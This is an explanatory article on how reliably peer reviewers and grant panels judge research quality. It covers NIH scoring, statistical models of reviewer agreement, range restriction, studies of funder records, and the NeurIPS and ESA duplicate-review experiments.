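# Reliability of peer review and grant panels in judging research quality

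## How is research quality judged, and what would make the judgment reliable?

Peer review is the assessment of a scientific paper or funding proposal by other experts in the field. Journals and conferences use it to decide what to publish, and funders use it to decide which projects to pay for. Most reviewers are working scientists who review alongside their own research, and a paper or proposal commonly has two or three reviewers. Many journals that now depend on peer review are older than the practice. *Science*, founded in 1880, left decisions to its own editors until the 1950s. It turned to outside experts after its editors complained about doing hundreds of technical reviews themselves, according to *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals* (Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues, 2026).

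### Finished papers and proposals

A reviewer of a finished paper can check whether the methods are sound and the conclusions follow from the data, but most venues ask for more than that. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks its 2026 reviewers to assess quality (roughly, technical soundness), clarity, significance and originality. Significance includes whether other people are likely to use the ideas or build on them. Reviewers can't determine this from the paper alone, so reviewing even a finished paper involves some prediction.

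Some journals try to exclude predictions of a finding's importance from their assessments, or to keep them separate. Under PLOS's *Initial evaluation of manuscripts*, *PLOS One* editors judge validity and rigour without considering how important or novel the findings seem. *eLife* publishes separate ratings for the significance of the findings (from "useful" to "landmark") and the strength of the evidence (from "inadequate" to "exceptional").

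Selective journals reject most papers before full peer review. *Science* received 68,047 submissions between 2015 and 2020. Zhang and colleagues found that its editors rejected 28.1% outright and sent 69.5% to a board of outside advisers for a quick rating, then rejected three quarters of that group. The journal accepted 35.3% of the papers that went on to full peer review, or 6.1% of all submissions.

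A reviewer of a grant proposal reads a plan for work that has not been done, and has to guess whether the experiments will succeed and whether the answer will matter. The *Simplified Peer Review Framework* of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, defines the overall impact score as "the likelihood for the project to exert a sustained, powerful influence" on its field. A project can fail even when the panel estimated that likelihood well. In its guide for reviewers, NIH (2025) says that all research carries a risk of failure, and that reviewers should weigh the risk against the possible advance rather than try to eliminate it. One failed project is therefore little evidence about the quality of the panel that chose it, and only a record over many projects could show whether the panel forecasts well.

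### One grant review, step by step

NIH's procedure is a useful example because many studies of grant review use NIH data. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes the usual steps, and two NIH institutes explain the calculations.

1. NIH assigns the application to a study section, which is its name for a grant panel (a group of experts who score and discuss proposals together). At least three members read the application closely and write critiques.
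2. Each of these assigned reviewers gives whole-number scores from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). One score is for the importance of the research, another for its rigour and feasibility, and a third is a preliminary score for overall impact. Reviewers do not score the team's expertise and resources. They mark them as sufficient or explain what is missing.
3. Applications whose average preliminary score falls in roughly the top half go forward to discussion at the panel's meeting. The rest get written critiques and no final score.
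4. After the discussion every voting member of the panel, including those who were not assigned the application, privately enters an overall impact score.
5. NIH averages the votes, rounds to one decimal place and multiplies by 10. In the example in NIAID's *Scoring & Summary Statements*, from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, an average of 1.34 becomes 1.3 and then 13. The best possible result is 10 and the worst is 90.
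6. Many applications also get a percentile. It ranks the application against the others that the same study section reviewed at its last three meetings, as NINDS's *Scoring and Summary Statements*, from the neurology institute, explains. Applications that go to a one-off special panel get none.
7. Programme staff, who are NIH employees and not panel members, read the scores and critiques, consider the institute's priorities, and propose a list of awards to its leadership.

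NIH tells reviewers that the importance score sets a ceiling on the overall impact score, since a strong method cannot make a minor question more consequential. The overall score is also not an average of the other scores. According to NIAID, the other panel members can see the assigned reviewers' scores when they vote. Agreement in the final vote may therefore be partly imitation, so researchers measuring agreement generally use the preliminary scores.

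Step 3 changed after a lapse in federal funding led NIH to cancel more than 370 review meetings between October 1 and November 14, 2025. Those meetings would have covered more than 24,000 applications. *Emergency Modifications to NIH Peer Review* (Reed, 2025) announced that panels would discuss only about the top third of applications. The middle third would be labeled "competitive but not discussed", and the lowest third would drop out. *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (NIH, 2026) extends these changes to the January 2027 funding round, for which NIH already had more than 35,000 applications under review in September.

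An application in the middle third gets three written critiques and no final score, but it can still be funded. NIH's *My Application Was Scored as “Competitive But Not Discussed” During Review* (2026) explains that programme staff may recommend it to the institute's director, for example because it fits a priority or balances the portfolio. NIH has also proposed to stop reporting final scores altogether.

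### Reliability, validity and bias

A panel's judgment can go wrong in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

Reliability is the degree to which a different set of reviewers would give the same scores. If one expert gives a proposal a 2 and an equally qualified colleague gives it a 7, whether it is funded depends on which of them NIH happened to ask.

Validity is how well a score tracks what it is meant to measure, such as the later value of the research. Reviewers who all scored proposals by the length of the reference list would agree perfectly, but their scores would have almost no validity.

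Bias is a systematic effect on scores from something other than quality. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, measured one such effect using a finance paper that a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher had written together. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it and varied which author's name the reviewers saw. Rejection was recommended by 23% of reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 48% of those who saw no name, and 65% of those who saw only the junior author's name. *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers’ Willingness to Review*, a conference summary of the same experiment, gives 534 completed reports, a little over 100 for each of the five versions of the invitation and manuscript. The gap is far too wide to be chance, although the experiment tested only one paper in one field.

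This is evidence of bias because the assignment was random. At *Science*, Zhang and colleagues found that 11.6% of papers from the most prestigious fifth of corresponding authors were accepted, against 3.4% for the two least prestigious fifths. Some of that gap may come from favouritism and some from better laboratories producing better papers, but the journal's records cannot separate the two.

### A model of the score

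Most research on reviewer agreement starts from a simple model:

score = quality + reviewer error

Quality varies from proposal to proposal but is the same for everyone who reads a given proposal. Error varies from one reading to the next. The model assumes that errors average out to zero and are unrelated to quality and to one another. Variance is the standard measure of spread (the average squared distance from the mean), and because the two parts are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the scores. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, define inter-rater reliability as the share that comes from the proposals:

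reliability = var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))

Suppose the variance of quality is 1 and the variance of error is 4. Reliability is then 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, which means that a fifth of the variance in scores comes from differences between proposals and the rest from who happened to read them.

The expected correlation between two reviewers' scores is also 0.2. Their scores for a proposal share only the proposal's quality, so the covariance is var(quality), or 1. Each reviewer's scores have a variance of 5. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which gives 1 / (√5 × √5) = 0.2. Researchers can therefore estimate reliability without observing quality, provided that each proposal has at least two scores.

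A reliability of 0.2 is poor by a rule of thumb from psychological testing. Erosheva and colleagues cite this rule, which rates values below 0.4 as poor, 0.4 to 0.59 as fair, 0.6 to 0.74 as good and 0.75 or above as excellent. If two proposals differ in quality by one standard deviation, a sizeable gap, and each gets a single score with a reliability of 0.2, the better one scores higher about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. Averaging the scores of several reviewers improves the odds.

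Reliability also limits validity. Under the model, the correlation between a score and true quality is the square root of reliability, here about 0.45. Scores this noisy could not predict the value of research well even if everyone agreed on how to measure value.

The model is crude because it does not separate mistakes from other differences between reviewers. A reviewer who marks everybody harshly adds to the error, although a funder could in principle correct for harshness. A statistician and a biologist who notice different flaws in a paper also count as disagreeing, although an editor may have picked them for their different expertise. Erosheva and colleagues note that a deliberate mix of expertise can lower reliability and still lead to better decisions.

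The most awkward problem is shared error, a mistake that several reviewers make together. Reviewers who all see the laureate's name may lean the same way, in which case their errors are not independent. If the total variance is still 5, but 1 comes from quality, 1 from shared error and 3 from error peculiar to each reviewer, the correlation between two reviewers is (1 + 1) / 5 = 0.4. Agreement has doubled but the scores track quality no better, so high agreement is weaker evidence of good judgment than it looks.

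### Range restriction

In the earlier example, quality had a variance of 1 and error a variance of 4. If a first screening removes the weak proposals, the remaining ones are more alike, and the variance of quality might fall to 0.25. The reviewers are as careful as before, so the variance of error stays at 4. Reliability then drops from 0.2 to 0.25 / 4.25, or about 0.06, and the correlation between score and quality drops from 0.45 to 0.24. This fall in measured reliability or validity among items of similar quality is called range restriction.

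Erosheva and colleagues showed that estimates of reviewer reliability depend on the range of applications included, using a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications from 2014 to 2016. Across the full range, reliability was 0.34 for a single reviewer's preliminary score and 0.61 for the average of three reviewers' scores. When they kept only the top-scoring applications, and these made up less than about 70% of the sample, the single-reviewer estimate fell to zero.

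That zero somewhat exaggerates how little reviewers agree. The researchers had to pick the top proposals by the same scores whose agreement they were measuring, which narrows the differences between proposals more than selecting on true quality would. The usual statistical method also returns exactly zero whenever proposals' average scores differ by less than expected from reviewer noise alone. With two or three reviewers per proposal, that can happen even when the true value is above zero.

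Erosheva and colleagues conclude that an inter-rater reliability of zero for a narrow set of proposals does not show peer review to be arbitrary. They are right about the process as a whole, since reviewers plainly can tell strong applications from weak ones. But funders rarely struggle to reject weak applications. They struggle to choose among the good ones, and the low reliability is the relevant figure for that choice. The rating scale gives little help there either. Nakamura, Rubinstein and colleagues, in *Testing of 2 Application Ranking Approaches at the National Institutes of Health*, report a concern that reviewers effectively have only half of NIH's nine-point scale for rating the competitive half of applications.

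### What stands in for quality

The model represents quality as a number, but nobody can measure that number directly. Zhang and colleagues point out that a manuscript has no objective measure of quality independent of expert evaluation, and Erosheva and colleagues find no accepted "gold standard" for grant review either. Researchers who test validity therefore have to use a substitute measure, and each substitute has faults.

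Publications are easy to count, but journals select papers through peer review, so using them to test peer review is partly circular. Citations show that other scientists noticed a piece of work, but they take years to build up and depend on the size of the field and the fame of the author. A paper can also be cited because its errors are interesting. Critics cited by Erosheva and colleagues object that both counts fail to track novelty, rigour and potential. Patents are a closer measure of practical use but miss research with no commercial application. Later expert opinion, in which specialists look back on the finished work, is probably closest to what funders mean by quality, but it is subject to the same kinds of reviewer error and bias that the test was supposed to detect.

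All of these substitutes are also hard to apply to projects that were never funded, because those projects usually have no results to count. Funding agencies have also tended to keep unsuccessful applications confidential, so many studies compare winners only with other winners, which is range restriction again. A weak correlation between panel scores and later citations can therefore come from noisy scores, the shortcomings of citations, or the narrow range of projects compared, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which.

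## How often do reviewers of the same grant proposal agree?

Two reviewers of the same grant proposal usually agree only weakly. In the records of large funders, the correlation between two reviewers' scores mostly falls between 0.2 and 0.4, and in two experiments with NIH applications it was below 0.1. Averages of three or four reviews are more reliable, with a reliability of 0.5 to 0.65 in most of those records. How much the weak agreement counts against peer review depends on which proposals the researchers compared and why the reviewers disagreed.

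### A second review of 150 proposals

The best-known early test, Cole, Cole and Simon's *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), used 150 proposals recently submitted to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research. There were 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. In each field, NSF had funded 25 and declined 25. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences sent every proposal to about four new reviewers, roughly the number NSF had used.

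The researchers then ranked the 50 proposals in each field twice, once by the average NSF rating and once by the average new rating. If a proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other, they counted it as a reversal of NSF's decision. About 25% of proposals switched halves, compared with the 50% expected from two unrelated rankings. Cole and colleagues concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on the proposal and its applicant and half on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

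Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected that nobody had reversed a decision. NSF staff chose from the full set of applications, and in 1975 they had funded between 36% and 41% of new proposals in these fields, not half. They also read the reviewers' comments, and in economics they consulted a panel, which the experiment did not repeat. Counting reversals also exaggerates small differences. A proposal that came 25th in one ranking and 26th in the other counted as a reversal, although the two groups had almost agreed about it.

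Harnad also argued, correctly, that the 25% figure adds nothing to a simpler result, the correlation between the two sets of average ratings, which was 0.60 to 0.66 depending on the field. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.6 alone would put about 30% of proposals on opposite sides of the median in the two sets.

These objections are mostly about how to describe the result. For one proposal in four, two groups of about four qualified reviewers still disagreed about which half it belonged in. The psychologist Domenic Cicchetti later estimated the reliability of reviews for the same proposals. Erosheva and colleagues give his estimates as 0.18 to 0.37 for a single reviewer and 0.48 to 0.68 for the average of about four.

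### Two experiments with NIH applications

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reported much less agreement. The researchers recreated NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real oncology applications. Most reviewers scored two applications, so each application had about three scores. The researchers analysed the scores and written critiques that reviewers produced independently before any meeting.

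The estimated reliability of a single score was zero. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 83 scores, and its 95% confidence interval extends to 0.14. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, used a different statistic and reported a value of 0.08 for individual reviewers in the same project's mock panels.

Reviewers agreed no more in their written critiques than in their scores. Those who read the same application did not find similar strengths and weaknesses, and they had no common way of turning the number of each into a score. One reviewer might list five weaknesses and give a 2, while another might list two and give a 4. Each reviewer was self-consistent, however, and Pier told Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that this contrast was the surprising part.

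Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used a larger experiment from the same research programme. In it, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals for $300, using NIH's own forms and instructions. Each proposal received about 26 reviews, compared with about three at NIH, which makes it much easier to separate differences between proposals from differences between reviewers.

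NIH had funded half of the proposals at the first attempt. The other half were the original versions of proposals that NIH had turned down and then funded after revision. The original panels had given the first group an average score of 1.9 and the second group 3.9 on NIH's scale, where lower scores are better.

The new reviewers' scores showed very little consistent difference between the 48 proposals. Forscher and colleagues estimated that the average overall score from three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, which corresponds to about 0.08 for one reviewer. Reviewers agreed least on the research's significance and innovation and most on the applicant, where the reliability for three reviewers was about 0.3. The researchers suggest that applicants may be easier to rate because reviewers can count their past papers and grants. If so, the higher agreement shows only that reviewers relied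 on the same counts.

The experiment was part of a study of race and gender bias, so the researchers replaced the applicants' names with invented ones. Reviewers knew that the proposals were altered versions of real ones and a few years old. They expected a conference call with other reviewers that never took place, and no money depended on their scores. About 58% had served on an NIH panel. The reviewers may have been less careful than a real panel because they had less experience and less at stake, although each acted as lead reviewer, the role that carries the most responsibility at NIH.

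### Records from large funders

Funders' own records come from real funding decisions and contain far more reviews. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, analysed 23,414 reviews of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund between 1999 and 2009. The fund supports every field of research and sends proposals to reviewers abroad, who score them from 0 to 100. The reliability was 0.26 for a single score and 0.50 for the average of the 2.8 reviews that a typical proposal received.

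The scores had a standard deviation of 15.6 points, and a reliability of 0.26 means that about three quarters of the variance comes from differences between reviewers of the same proposal. If reviewer error roughly follows a bell curve, two reviewers of one proposal would differ by about 15 points on average, nearly the standard deviation of all the scores.

Agreement also varied by field. The reliability of a single review was 0.32 in the humanities, 0.26 in the natural sciences, 0.21 in the social sciences and 0.18 in the biosciences. This contradicts the common expectation that scientists agree about quality more readily than humanists do.

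The newest large study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), found similar overall figures. The researchers collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders: the national research council, a cancer charity and two foundations. After exclusions, they analysed 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications. They published their hypotheses and methods before running the analysis, which made it harder to select convenient results. A single review had a reliability between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging each application's reviews, typically three to five of them, raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65.

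Other studies report good agreement because they measure it differently. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, examined 24,897 proposals to a European Union programme, each with three reviewers. They measured how far the reviewers' scores were from their average. The median distance was 5.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100, which they describe as good general agreement.

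Reviewers can give similar scores even when they rank the proposals differently. If nearly all scores fall between 80 and 95, reviewers will never be far apart in points, but a five-point difference may decide which proposals are funded. In the Norwegian data, reviewers for the Foundation Dam, one of the two foundations, had the smallest average distance between their scores of any funder, 0.54 points on a seven-point scale. They also had the lowest reliability, 0.18, because the foundation's scores were bunched closely together.

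### Did the studies compare only good proposals?

Erosheva and colleagues wrote partly in response to Pier's finding of zero agreement, which other researchers had cited as evidence of "complete arbitrariness" in peer review. They object that when all the proposals are of similar quality, reviewers have few differences to agree on, a problem called range restriction. The table lists the studies from the widest range of proposals to the narrowest.

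| Source | Proposals | Range of quality | Reliability of one review | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erosheva and colleagues, American Institute of Biological Sciences | 72 | All applications | 0.37 | 0.64 (3 reviews) |
| Erosheva and colleagues, NIH | 2,076 | All applications | 0.34 | 0.61 (3 reviews) |
| Mutz and colleagues, Austria | 8,329 | All applications | 0.26 | 0.50 (2.8 reviews) |
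| Hesselberg and colleagues, Norway | 24,690 | Applications with at least two comparable reviews | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 (3.5–4.7 reviews) |
| Cicchetti, NSF | 150 | Half funded, half declined | 0.18–0.37 | 0.48–0.68 (about 4 reviews) |
| Forscher and colleagues, NIH | 48 | Half funded at once, half after revision | About 0.08 | 0.2 (3 reviews) |
| Pier and colleagues, NIH | 25 | All eventually funded | 0 | 0 (3 reviews) |

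The objection applies strongly to Pier's sample. NIH had funded all 25 applications, some at once and others after revision, which puts them in roughly the top 18%. That range is far narrower than the top 70%, where the estimates by Erosheva and colleagues had already fallen to about zero. Ordinary NIH reviewers could therefore have produced Pier's result, and Pier's team acknowledged they could not say whether the finding held for a whole pool of applications.

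The objection is weaker for the experiment with 412 scientists, because half of the proposals had failed at the first attempt and the original panels had scored the two halves two points apart. The range of quality was still restricted, however. All of the rejected proposals won funding after revision, and the original panels had considered only four of the 48 too weak to discuss. NIH panels at that time commonly left about half of their applications undiscussed, so the sample contained hardly any proposals from the bottom half.

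In a rough calculation, if the sample covered exactly the top half of a bell-shaped range of quality, the variance of quality would be about 64% smaller than in the full range. If reviewer error stayed the same, the single-review reliability of 0.34 in the full NIH data would then drop to about 0.16. The experiment found a reliability of about half that. Range restriction therefore probably explains much of the difference but not all of it, although 48 proposals are too few for a precise estimate.

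The invented names may explain some of the remaining difference, since they removed any agreement that came from a shared opinion of a famous laboratory. If so, the lower figure would better measure how far reviewers agree about the research itself. But reviewers with nothing at stake may also have been careless, which would lower agreement too, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

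Range restriction cannot explain the modest agreement in studies that include every application. In the Austrian and Norwegian data, which were not deliberately limited to strong proposals, a single review had a reliability below 0.3. Averages of three or more reviews are reasonably reliable by comparison, and funders mostly rely on these averages.

NIH asks reviewers to place each application among all possible applications. Erosheva and colleagues also argue that reviewers may concentrate on spotting the weak ones, and might draw finer distinctions among the strong ones if a funder asked them to. This is plausible, but it is a better defense of the reviewers than of the procedure. Erosheva and colleagues cite studies showing that reviewers tend to stick to their first scores when a panel discusses the stronger applications, and that panels follow those scores closely.

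Reviewers agree least about applications near the funding line. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* used a hypothetical cut-off that made applications fundable if they scored below 2.0 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable in 81–82% of cases for the poorer applications, but in only 33–35% for the top-scoring ones. Reviewers' scores were closer together for the top applications, but the fundable range was narrow (1.0 to 1.9), so a small difference was enough to put two reviewers on opposite sides of the line.

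### Why reviewers disagree

Two reviewers can score the same proposal differently because one has stricter standards, they weigh the criteria differently, or they noticed different things. Researchers have tested the first explanation most directly.

Differences in strictness explain little of the disagreement in the Norwegian records. When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted every reviewer's scores for individual harshness and leniency, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. In the experiment by Forscher and colleagues, some reviewers scored consistently lower than others, but by far the largest part of the variation came from how particular reviewers responded to particular proposals, along with whatever else varied from one review to the next.

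Pier's finding that reviewers convert weaknesses into scores in different ways seems to conflict with the Norwegian finding, since reviewers who each consistently follow their own rule have different standards. The two findings may be compatible, however. Pier's reviewers mostly scored two applications each, which is weak evidence that they follow consistent rules. Many Norwegian reviewers scored dozens of applications for the same funder and may have learned from one another how to use the scale.

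There is some evidence that training can help reviewers agree. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) had 75 professors of public health score short descriptions of proposals on NIH's scale. Those who watched a brief training video agreed more, whether or not they had experience as reviewers. However, matching a short description to a point on the scale is much easier than judging a whole proposal. A later review of ten controlled trials, cited by Hesselberg's team, found no clear evidence that any training method works.

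Reviewers disagree about individual criteria, so differences in how they weight those criteria are not the main cause of their disagreement about overall scores. Two reviewers who differed only in weighting might both think that a question is important and the method is shaky, but give different overall scores because one cares more about the question. In the experiment with 412 scientists, the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability below about 0.25 on every criterion except the applicant. Erosheva and colleagues cite Australian research in which reviewers agreed no better on specific criteria, such as originality and methodology, than on the overall score.

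Reviewers can still weigh considerations differently within a criterion, because "significance" covers both practical use and theoretical interest. Mutz and colleagues suggest that social scientists similarly hold more divergent standards of good research than natural scientists do. After they adjusted for other factors, the variance between proposals was about twice as large in the social sciences as in the natural sciences, which should have made agreement easier. But reviewers of the same proposal also differed much more from one another, so reliability was hardly any higher. The researchers inferred this difference in standards from the scores and did not ask reviewers what standards they used. They suggest that funders could choose reviewers who share the applicant's approach, but this would raise agreement partly by removing critics from rival schools.

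The third explanation is that reviewers notice different facts. The critiques in Pier's study support this, since reviewers of the same application listed different strengths and weaknesses. Forscher and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted types of words in critiques, such as praise, criticism and references to ability. Reviewers of the same proposal used these words at unrelated rates, while each reviewer's style carried over from one proposal to the next. Word counts are a crude measure, though, because two critiques can make the same point in different words. Even a careful list of weaknesses does not show whether a reviewer missed a flaw or thought it too minor to mention, so it is hard to tell whether reviewers notice different facts or weigh the same facts differently.

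Hesselberg and colleagues found that outside experts chosen for their knowledge of the topic disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers. They had predicted that specialists would agree more, as we would expect if reviewers disagreed mainly because some of them did not understand the proposal. They suggest that specialists see more of the issues on which informed people differ, although funders may also send experts the most complicated applications. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers with more expertise agreed about fundability no more often than pairs with less.

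Reviewers may agree a little more when they put in more time and effort. In the Norwegian data, those whose role required a thorough assessment disagreed about 6% less. The reviewers' age and gender and the size of the grant made little or no difference. Reviewers disagreed more about some applications than others, which Hesselberg and colleagues attribute to ambiguity in the proposals or the criteria.

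Harnad argued that some disagreement is useful, since scientists who all judged alike would miss the same things. This argument is strongest when reviewers notice different real flaws, because an editor or funder can combine their findings. It does not justify disagreement that arises because a reviewer would have scored the same proposal differently a week later. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* calls a reviewer's consistency over time test-retest reliability, and notes that most research has measured agreement between reviewers instead. None of the large studies above had the same person score a proposal twice, so they cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences of opinion and how much from passing variation in each reviewer's judgment.

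## Would a second committee accept the same papers?

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees to test how much acceptance depends on who reviews the paper. In both experiments, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

### The 2014 experiment

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 NeurIPS conference, picked 170 of its 1,678 submissions at random to be reviewed twice. They split the reviewers between two committees at random. They divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a set of papers and help decide which to accept, by hand so that both committees covered the same expertise. Each copy of a paper had an area chair and at least three reviewers, and the authors replied to each set of reviews separately. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee chose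 to accept it.

Four papers dropped out. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the decisions on the other 166:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that committee 1 accepted (49%), and committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that committee 2 accepted (50%). In total, the committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers (26%).

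Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree about 37.5% of them (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), and each would reject 75% of the other's choices. On both measures, the real committees were only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The "half" is a rough figure because each committee accepted so few papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would accept between 38% and 64% of the papers on the list again. People also cite a higher figure, 57%, for the share reversed. The computer scientist Eric Price calculated it soon after the conference using the committees' target acceptance rate of 22.5%, but they actually accepted about 26% of these papers.

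### The repeat in 2021

By 2021 NeurIPS had grown to 9,122 submissions, and many researchers suspected that its decisions had become more random. That year's chairs repeated the 2014 experiment and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). This time they did not tell the committees that any papers had been copied. In 2014 the area chairs had known which papers were duplicates and might have treated them more kindly.

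The analysis covers 882 duplicated papers. Both committees accepted 99 of them, only one committee accepted 203, and both rejected 462. Authors withdrew the remaining 118 after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed about 23.0% of the papers, compared with 35.1% for random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Of the two committees' 401 acceptances, 203 (50.6%) were for papers that the other committee rejected. With random decisions, that share would have been 77%.

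These results are very close to those from 2014, so they show no sign that growth had made decisions less consistent. They are also more precise. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) gives a confidence interval of about 45% to 57% for the share of reversed acceptances.

The 23% figure slightly understates the disagreement because it counts every withdrawn paper as an agreement. Huang points out that without those papers, the committees disagreed about 203 of 764, or 26.6%. The share of reversed acceptances stays the same, since neither committee had accepted a withdrawn paper.

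Authors' behaviour may have biased the result in the opposite direction. Some told the chairs that they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with the higher scores, and for 50 papers the authors commented on that copy alone. Uneven replies could make two committees disagree more often. But NeurIPS accepted only two of those 50 papers, so these cases explain very few of the 203 disagreements. Less obvious differences in effort may have had some effect.

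Many of the disagreements were mild. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go up or down a level. Disagreement falls from 23% to 16% if a rejection paired with a weak acceptance counts as agreement. The chairs later showed committee members the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of responses, the member called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the member stood by the original decision, and in 7%, thought the other committee was right.

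Other disagreements were more serious. Sometimes one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions.

### Why a half-changed list is compatible with 77% agreement

The committees agreed on 77% of decisions in 2021, which sounds hard to square with reversing half of the acceptances. The two percentages have different denominators. The first counts all 882 papers, and 580 of the 679 agreements were about papers that neither committee accepted. The second counts only acceptances. A simple formula connects them:

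share of acceptances reversed = disagreement rate / (2 × acceptance rate)

The 2 is needed because the disagreements are spread over both committees' lists of accepted papers, while each acceptance rate describes only one list. For 2021 the formula gives 0.230 / (2 × 0.227), or 0.51. If a conference accepted only 5% of papers, two committees could agree on 95% of decisions and still each reject half of the papers the other accepted.

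Lower acceptance rates also make the list more arbitrary in practice. NeurIPS presents most accepted papers as posters and picks a few for talks, called orals and spotlights. Using these categories and the area chairs' notes on borderline decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective:

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Acceptances reversed | Reversed if random |
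|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 89% | 97% |
| Actual list without the weaker posters | 16.0% | 63% | 84% |
| Actual list | 22.7% | 51% | 77% |
| Actual list plus the stronger rejections | 34.4% | 43% | 66% |

The lower the acceptance rate, the larger the share of acceptances a second committee would reverse, because a very high score usually takes luck as well as quality, and the luck does not carry over to new reviewers. When the threshold is higher, more of the papers just above it got there because of a generous reviewer, and more papers of similar quality fall just below it. In 2021 the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.59. If scores follow a bell curve and committees accept strictly by score, that correlation alone implies that a second committee would reverse about 49% of the first committee's acceptances at an acceptance rate of 23%, 62% at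 a rate of 10%, and 74% at a rate of 3%.

The committees agreed even less on orals and spotlights. One picked 29 papers and the other 25, with only three in common. Those numbers are small, and the choice also depended on which papers would interest a broad audience. The estimates for acceptance rates of 16.0% and 34.4% have a different weakness, because they rely on area chairs' notes that were not always up to date. When chairs changed decisions late to keep standards even, some area chairs did not update their notes, and nine rejected papers ended up marked as candidates for downgrading.

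Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that NeurIPS would be more arbitrary if it were more selective, but might not be much less arbitrary if it were less selective. The first claim is well supported. The second depends on whether the results are compared with chance. Accepting 34% of papers would lower the share of reversed acceptances from 51% to 43%, which authors would notice. But that share would fall by a similar proportion if committees chose papers at random, so the reviewers would be no better at telling papers apart.

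### Clear rejections

The NeurIPS totals fit more than one account of what reviewers can recognise. Price shows that they would arise if committees reliably rejected half of all submissions and decided the rest by coin flip. They would also arise, roughly, if 7% of submissions were certain to be accepted and the rest were decided at random.

A smaller experiment helps to choose between these accounts. In 2018, two committees of 12 computer scientists each reviewed all 51 submissions to one track of the European Symposium on Algorithms (ESA). Bast, the track's chair, ran the experiment and reported it in *The ESA 2018 Track B Experiment* (2019). Each committee accepted 11 papers, and seven papers were on both lists, so each committee rejected only four of the other's choices. Bast took unusual care to make committee members respond to one another, which may have raised agreement. Because the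 lists are so short, replacing one paper would also change the overlap by several percentage points.

The committees agreed about the worst papers. Bast called a paper a clear reject if at least one reviewer gave it the lowest score and none gave it a positive one. According to her later article, *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment*, one committee had 20 clear rejects and the other had 17, and neither considered accepting any of the other's clear rejects. They agreed much less about the best papers. Nine papers got the top score from every reviewer in at least one committee. The other committee rejected four of these, and only two got top scores from both committees.

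This fits Price's first account better than his second, although committees do better than a coin flip when choosing among the rest. It also fits the 2021 table, where the committees' advantage over chance shrinks as the standard for acceptance rises. Much of the agreement on rejections overall would occur by chance. At NeurIPS in 2021, one committee rejected 85% of the papers that the other had not accepted, but a random committee would have rejected 77%. Reviewers reliably recognise a weak paper, but most rejected papers are not that weak.

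### How much of a score is opinion?

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a score reflects views that other reviewers do not share. Their model splits each score into three parts: the quality that all the paper's reviewers perceive, the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and the reviewer's own view of that paper. Fitted to about 6,000 scores from 2014, the model gave variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 for the three parts. After a correction for harshness, the reviewer's own view makes up 1.27 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about 50%, of the variance.

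They call this half subjective, although it includes reviewers' individual mistakes as well as their tastes. The other half, which they call objective, includes any errors the reviewers share.

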